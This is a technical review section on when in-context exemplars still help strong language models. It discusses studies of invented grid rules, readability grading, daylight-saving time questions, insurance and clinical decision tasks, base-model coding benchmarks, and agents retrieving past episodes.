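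## On which tasks do exemplars still help strong models?

Exemplars did little for strong models on school and competition mathematics. They can help more when a task depends on information the model can't have learned in training, such as an invented rule or a particular examiner's marking scale. Most recent studies test only whether exemplars help on such tasks, not whether carefully chosen ones work better than random ones.

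### Rules that exist only in the prompt

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a puzzle they cannot have solved in training. Unrelated words sit on a hidden grid. The prompt shows a random walk across the grid, a long list in which each word is a neighbour of the word before it. It then shows a few pairs of words that follow a rule and asks for the partner of a new word. The grid below underlies a sample prompt from *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same puzzle.

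| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |
| pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |

The pairs in the prompt include lime with fig and lemon with cherry, so the rule is to move two places to the right. The answer for pear is cucumber.

A model can score 33% without the map by guessing among three words, because the six pairs and the question use up 13 of the 16 words and no word appears in two pairs. In tests by Lepori and colleagues, open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters scored about 40% on this version. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some of them scored above 75%. They could learn the rule from the pairs, but they had trouble using a map they had to work out from the walk. Frontier reasoning models did better, though not reliably.

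Matsutani and colleagues' zero-shot prompt already contains the six pairs. They added exemplars, each a solved puzzle with its own walk, pairs and arrangement of words. With 32 exemplars, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with its reasoning turned off and a limit of 16 tokens per reply.

Some of the improvement comes from the elimination trick, because the solved puzzles show that the answer is always an unused word. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the query's walk, which destroys the map but leaves elimination possible. Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did almost as well on the shuffled walk as on the real one. GPT-6.1-Terra and the two other commercial models did clearly worse on the shuffled walk, so they had also learned to use the map.

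A simple classifier trained on the Qwen3 models' internal activations could tell which words were neighbours equally well with any number of exemplars. Erasing that information from the activations hurt the answers more when the prompt contained exemplars. These results suggest that the models had already formed the map and that the exemplars made them use it.

Replacing the exemplars' answers with random words lowered accuracy substantially here, whereas random labels did not in Min and colleagues' tests on classification tasks, which the models already knew.

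The study drew its exemplars at random, so it doesn't test selection. Exemplars from grids of a different shape also helped. The study also doesn't show whether GPT-6.1-Terra would need exemplars if it could reason before answering.

Reasoning did not always help earlier models learn a rule from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, on nine benchmarks where the model must infer a rule from examples, such as how to turn one list of numbers into another. Answering immediately beat step-by-step reasoning by 5.1 points on average. On the two benchmarks where they varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap grew as they added examples.

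Part of the loss came from the distance between the examples and the answer. When the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. The models were also bad at putting the rule into words. On MiniSCAN, an invented language, they stated the right rule and applied it in only 5.3% of cases, but answered 16.7% of the questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning. They often wrote down a wrong rule and still gave the right answer.

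Models trained to reason did no better overall than models that answered directly. On three of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, averaged 26.5% and used about a thirteenth as many tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored below all four models that answered directly.

One of the nine benchmarks was ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Later reasoning models have improved greatly on ARC, so frontier models probably no longer have this weakness.

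ARC puzzles come with their own examples, so there is nothing to select. Selection can matter when a task has a pool of examples that share one hidden rule, as it did when EASE searched for exemplars for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Scales and conventions

A model may understand a task but not know how a particular examiner marks it. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five open models with 9 to about 30 billion parameters to assign texts to difficulty levels, such as school grades. Every prompt defined the levels, and some also included one, two or three labelled texts per level.

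They measured agreement with human labels in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 when the model puts the texts in the same order as people do. Quadratic weighted kappa also checks the levels themselves:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_j (a_i-b_j)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the human level of text $i$, $b_i$ is the model's level and $n$ is the number of texts. The denominator is what the numerator would be on average if the model's levels were shuffled among the texts. Suppose three texts have levels 1, 2 and 3, and the model gives them 3, 4 and 5. The order is perfect, so $\rho=1$, but $\kappa=1-12/16=0.25$.

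The first exemplar per level raised $\rho$ by an average of 0.080 when the models scored directly and 0.016 when they used a built-in reasoning mode. Further exemplars did not raise $\rho$ on average. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that an exemplar partly substitutes for reasoning.

However, the two averages cover different models. Four models scored directly, but only two of them, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, have a reasoning mode. GLM-4.7-Flash gained almost nothing from its first exemplar even when it scored directly (0.005 on average over the four collections of texts). One of the largest gains came from Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning mode and rose from 0.147 to 0.572 on a collection with three levels. The gap between 0.080 and 0.016 therefore probably overstates how much reasoning replaces exemplars.

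The gap is also much smaller for $\kappa$, about 1.3 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. The table shows how Gemma-3-27B scored directly on two collections, Newsela (news articles rewritten for 11 school grades) and WeeBit (texts for five age groups).

| Exemplars per level | Newsela ρ | Newsela κ | WeeBit ρ | WeeBit κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.426 | 0.581 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.590 | 0.677 | 0.632 |
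| 2 | 0.791 | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.544 | 0.767 | 0.754 |

On Newsela, exemplars did not help Gemma put the articles in order, but the first one moved the levels Gemma assigned much closer to the human ones. Later exemplars lowered both scores slightly. Newsela articles are long, and across the study some prompts exceeded the length limit, which cut off the text to be graded.

These results are relevant to the common use of language models as graders. A grader that reasons before it scores and only has to rank answers probably loses little without exemplars. A grader whose marks must mean the same as a human examiner's, for example because 60 is a pass, should see at least one marked example per level. Written definitions of the levels also help, since removing them lowered $\rho$ by 0.013 to 0.133, depending on the model.

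The choice of examples may matter less. Thieffry and Martinc did not compare ways of choosing them, but in *S-GRADES* three random draws of examples barely changed how well models agreed with human essay graders. Small differences between graders also call for caution, because when Thieffry and Martinc reran their best set-up on the same 567 texts, on different hardware and with a different context length, 23% of the levels it assigned changed and $\rho$ moved by 0.122. The models tested are also much weaker than the frontier models that many people now use as graders.

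Clock time also has conventions. When clocks go forward at 2:00, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00, and when they go back, an hour repeats. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces a benchmark of questions about such conventions, with strict rules for the answer format. For example, the model may have to give both versions of a repeated time, with their offsets from universal time. Each type of question had its own fixed exemplars. The table shows accuracy on 500 realistic questions. The few-shot prompts also included the format rules, so the fair comparison is with the second column of scores.

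| Model | Brief instruction | Format rules | 2 exemplars | 4 exemplars | 8 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0% | 30.2% | 36.8% | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 28.0% | 45.0% | 42.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 73.2% | 73.0% | 76.6% | 74.0% | 67.8% |

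Exemplars helped the weakest model most. Phi-4 gained little or nothing from them once the prompt stated the format rules. GPT-5 nano, the strongest, did best with two exemplars, but the gain was not statistically significant.

GPT-5 nano's score falls after two exemplars because the runs with more exemplars returned fewer answers. The few-shot runs returned 478, 456 and 412 of the 500 answers, and the benchmark counts missing answers as wrong. Of the answers returned, about 80%, 81% and 82% were correct. If the unanswered questions were no harder than the others, exemplars helped the model more than the table shows, and eight were at least as good as two.

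The exemplars may also have misled the models on a few questions. They came from a synthetic training set in which the answers to questions about calendar weeks are apparently week numbers, while the 25 week questions in the realistic set require a date. A model that copied the week-number format would lose up to 5 points.

### Decisions in specialist fields

In *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with and without exemplars, which few studies have done for a recent frontier model. They gave the model a question and some retrieved passages, and asked for a decision and the evidence behind it. The four datasets cover clinical trial results, scientific claims, requests for insurance approval, and appeals against insurers' refusals. For each question, the exemplars were the eight training examples that shared the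 most words with it. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | No exemplars | Eight ordinary exemplars | Eight exemplars with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Scientific claims | 70.0% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Insurance approval | 74.0% | 66.5% | 99.5% |
| Insurance appeals | 74.1% | 86.2% | 89.5% |

Ordinary exemplars contained a question, the right decision and, where available, the sentences that an expert had marked as evidence. They raised accuracy on the appeals by 12 points, far more than chance would explain with 2,000 test cases. This may be because the retrieved rules don't settle every appeal, and past decisions show how strictly reviewers apply them. The gain on scientific claims was nine questions out of 300 and could be chance. On clinical trials, GPT-5.5 was already above 90% and the exemplars made no difference.

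Ordinary exemplars lowered accuracy on insurance approval by 7.5 points. That dataset has no marked evidence, so these exemplars paired a request with "approve", "deny" or "pend" without giving a reason. A similar-looking request may fall under a different rule, which would make its label misleading.

For the last column, GPT-5.5 briefly summarised the relevant passages for each training example without seeing the decision, and the exemplars included these summaries. Accuracy on insurance approval rose to 99.5%. The prompt also asked GPT-5.5 to summarise the new passages before deciding, so the gain may come partly from that extra step. Monajatipoor and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate its effect from that of the exemplars.

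With the same selection rule, changing what the exemplars contained made a difference of up to 33 points. The study didn't test random exemplars, so it can't show whether choosing by word overlap helped. It also tested other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but mainly reports their results with the summary method, which don't show how exemplars affected them. That comparison also appears to contain a copying error, because GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini Pro 3.1 have identical scores, token counts and response times on three of the four datasets.

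Exemplars can also supply vocabulary, as retrieved ones did for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it translated technical documents.

### Base models

A base model has learned only to continue text, so an exemplar also has to show it that the text is a test that calls for an answer. The technical report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with one worked exemplar and with none.

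| Base model | One exemplar | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models score about the same with one exemplar but differ by up to 26 points without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 38.1% with the exemplar, but its zero-shot scores on reasoning tasks were close to zero. The Alice model's pretraining ended with a stage on long reasoning traces, which may be why it does better when nothing in the prompt limits the length of its reasoning. The models also sampled their answers differently with and without the exemplar, so the exemplar may not account for the whole gap.

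The developers chose their exemplars for standard reasoning benchmarks by trying them and keeping those that gave consistently strong results on several models. They therefore think the choice matters for base models, but they did not compare their exemplars with randomly drawn ones. Selecting exemplars by their scores on the benchmark itself would also raise those scores a little by luck.

### Past episodes for agents

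An agent is a language model that works in steps, for example by clicking through a website or running commands. Its exemplars are records of earlier episodes, which researchers often call trajectories or memories. They can contain facts that the model could not work out by reasoning, such as which menu contains the refund form on a particular site.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reports that giving agents records of past episodes helps a lot, and that choosing those records well adds a smaller gain. Agents with no memory completed 31.5% of the tasks on WebArena (simulated websites), 36.6% on WorkArena (workplace software) and 47.1% on AppWorld (everyday apps). Agents given the past episode nearest to the task by embedding succeeded 56.1% of the time. Choosing the candidate episode whose summary best matched the task raised this to 62.3%. Picking at random from the five nearest episodes also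 did worse than using the best match.

The study also found that the chosen episode was usable 82.4% of the time for the nearest neighbour and 94.8% after the comparison of summaries. If usability explains the whole gain, this 12.4-point improvement raised the success rate by 6.2 points. An agent would then succeed about 65% of the time with a usable episode and about 15% with an irrelevant one, which is worse than with none. This estimate is rough because the tasks on which the retriever fails may also be harder. The benchmark also favours retrieval, since each task had a matching episode in the memory. Real agents often face tasks with no close precedent, so their selector would need to be able to return nothing.

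Agents may learn more from lessons drawn from past episodes than from the full records. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), the agent turns past episodes into short written rules of thumb. Compared with the same number of raw records, these rules raised success by 5.5% on execution tasks with about 20 episodes, and by 23.8% on search tasks with 40, where the raw records made the prompt very long. Insight-to-Solve similarly replaced a long reasoning trace with notes on reusable techniques.

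In the same study, rules chosen by GPT-5.2's ranking worked better than rules chosen by embedding similarity for most numbers of rules shown, especially on search tasks. The best result came with 20 rules, the largest number tested. A ranking model can read what a rule recommends, while the embeddings compared only the task descriptions.

Several other systems adapt older selection rules. *AgentSM* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. The agent retrieves the episode with the most similar question from the same database, which gives it a record of how the same tables were explored before. *MemComposer* (2026) includes a baseline, modelled on the complexity rule of Fu and colleagues, that ranks ten retrieved memories by length on the theory that longer ones contain more procedural detail.

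*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) diversifies exemplars by outcome, which MMR and DPPs do not consider. Its agent plays games and retrieves eight similar past positions, about half from successes and half from the rest, because ranking by similarity alone can return only positions from lost games. Two positions with almost identical text can be worth showing together if one led to a win and the other to a loss, but MMR would treat the second as a near-duplicate and lower its score.

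Even unrelated exemplars can help smaller models. Matsutani and colleagues gave open models random exemplars from Mind2Web, a benchmark in which the model picks the next click on a web page, and excluded any from the query's website. Accuracy still rose with the number of exemplars. These exemplars can't have contained facts about the site, so the models must have learned something general from them, such as the form of the answer or how to read a page's code.
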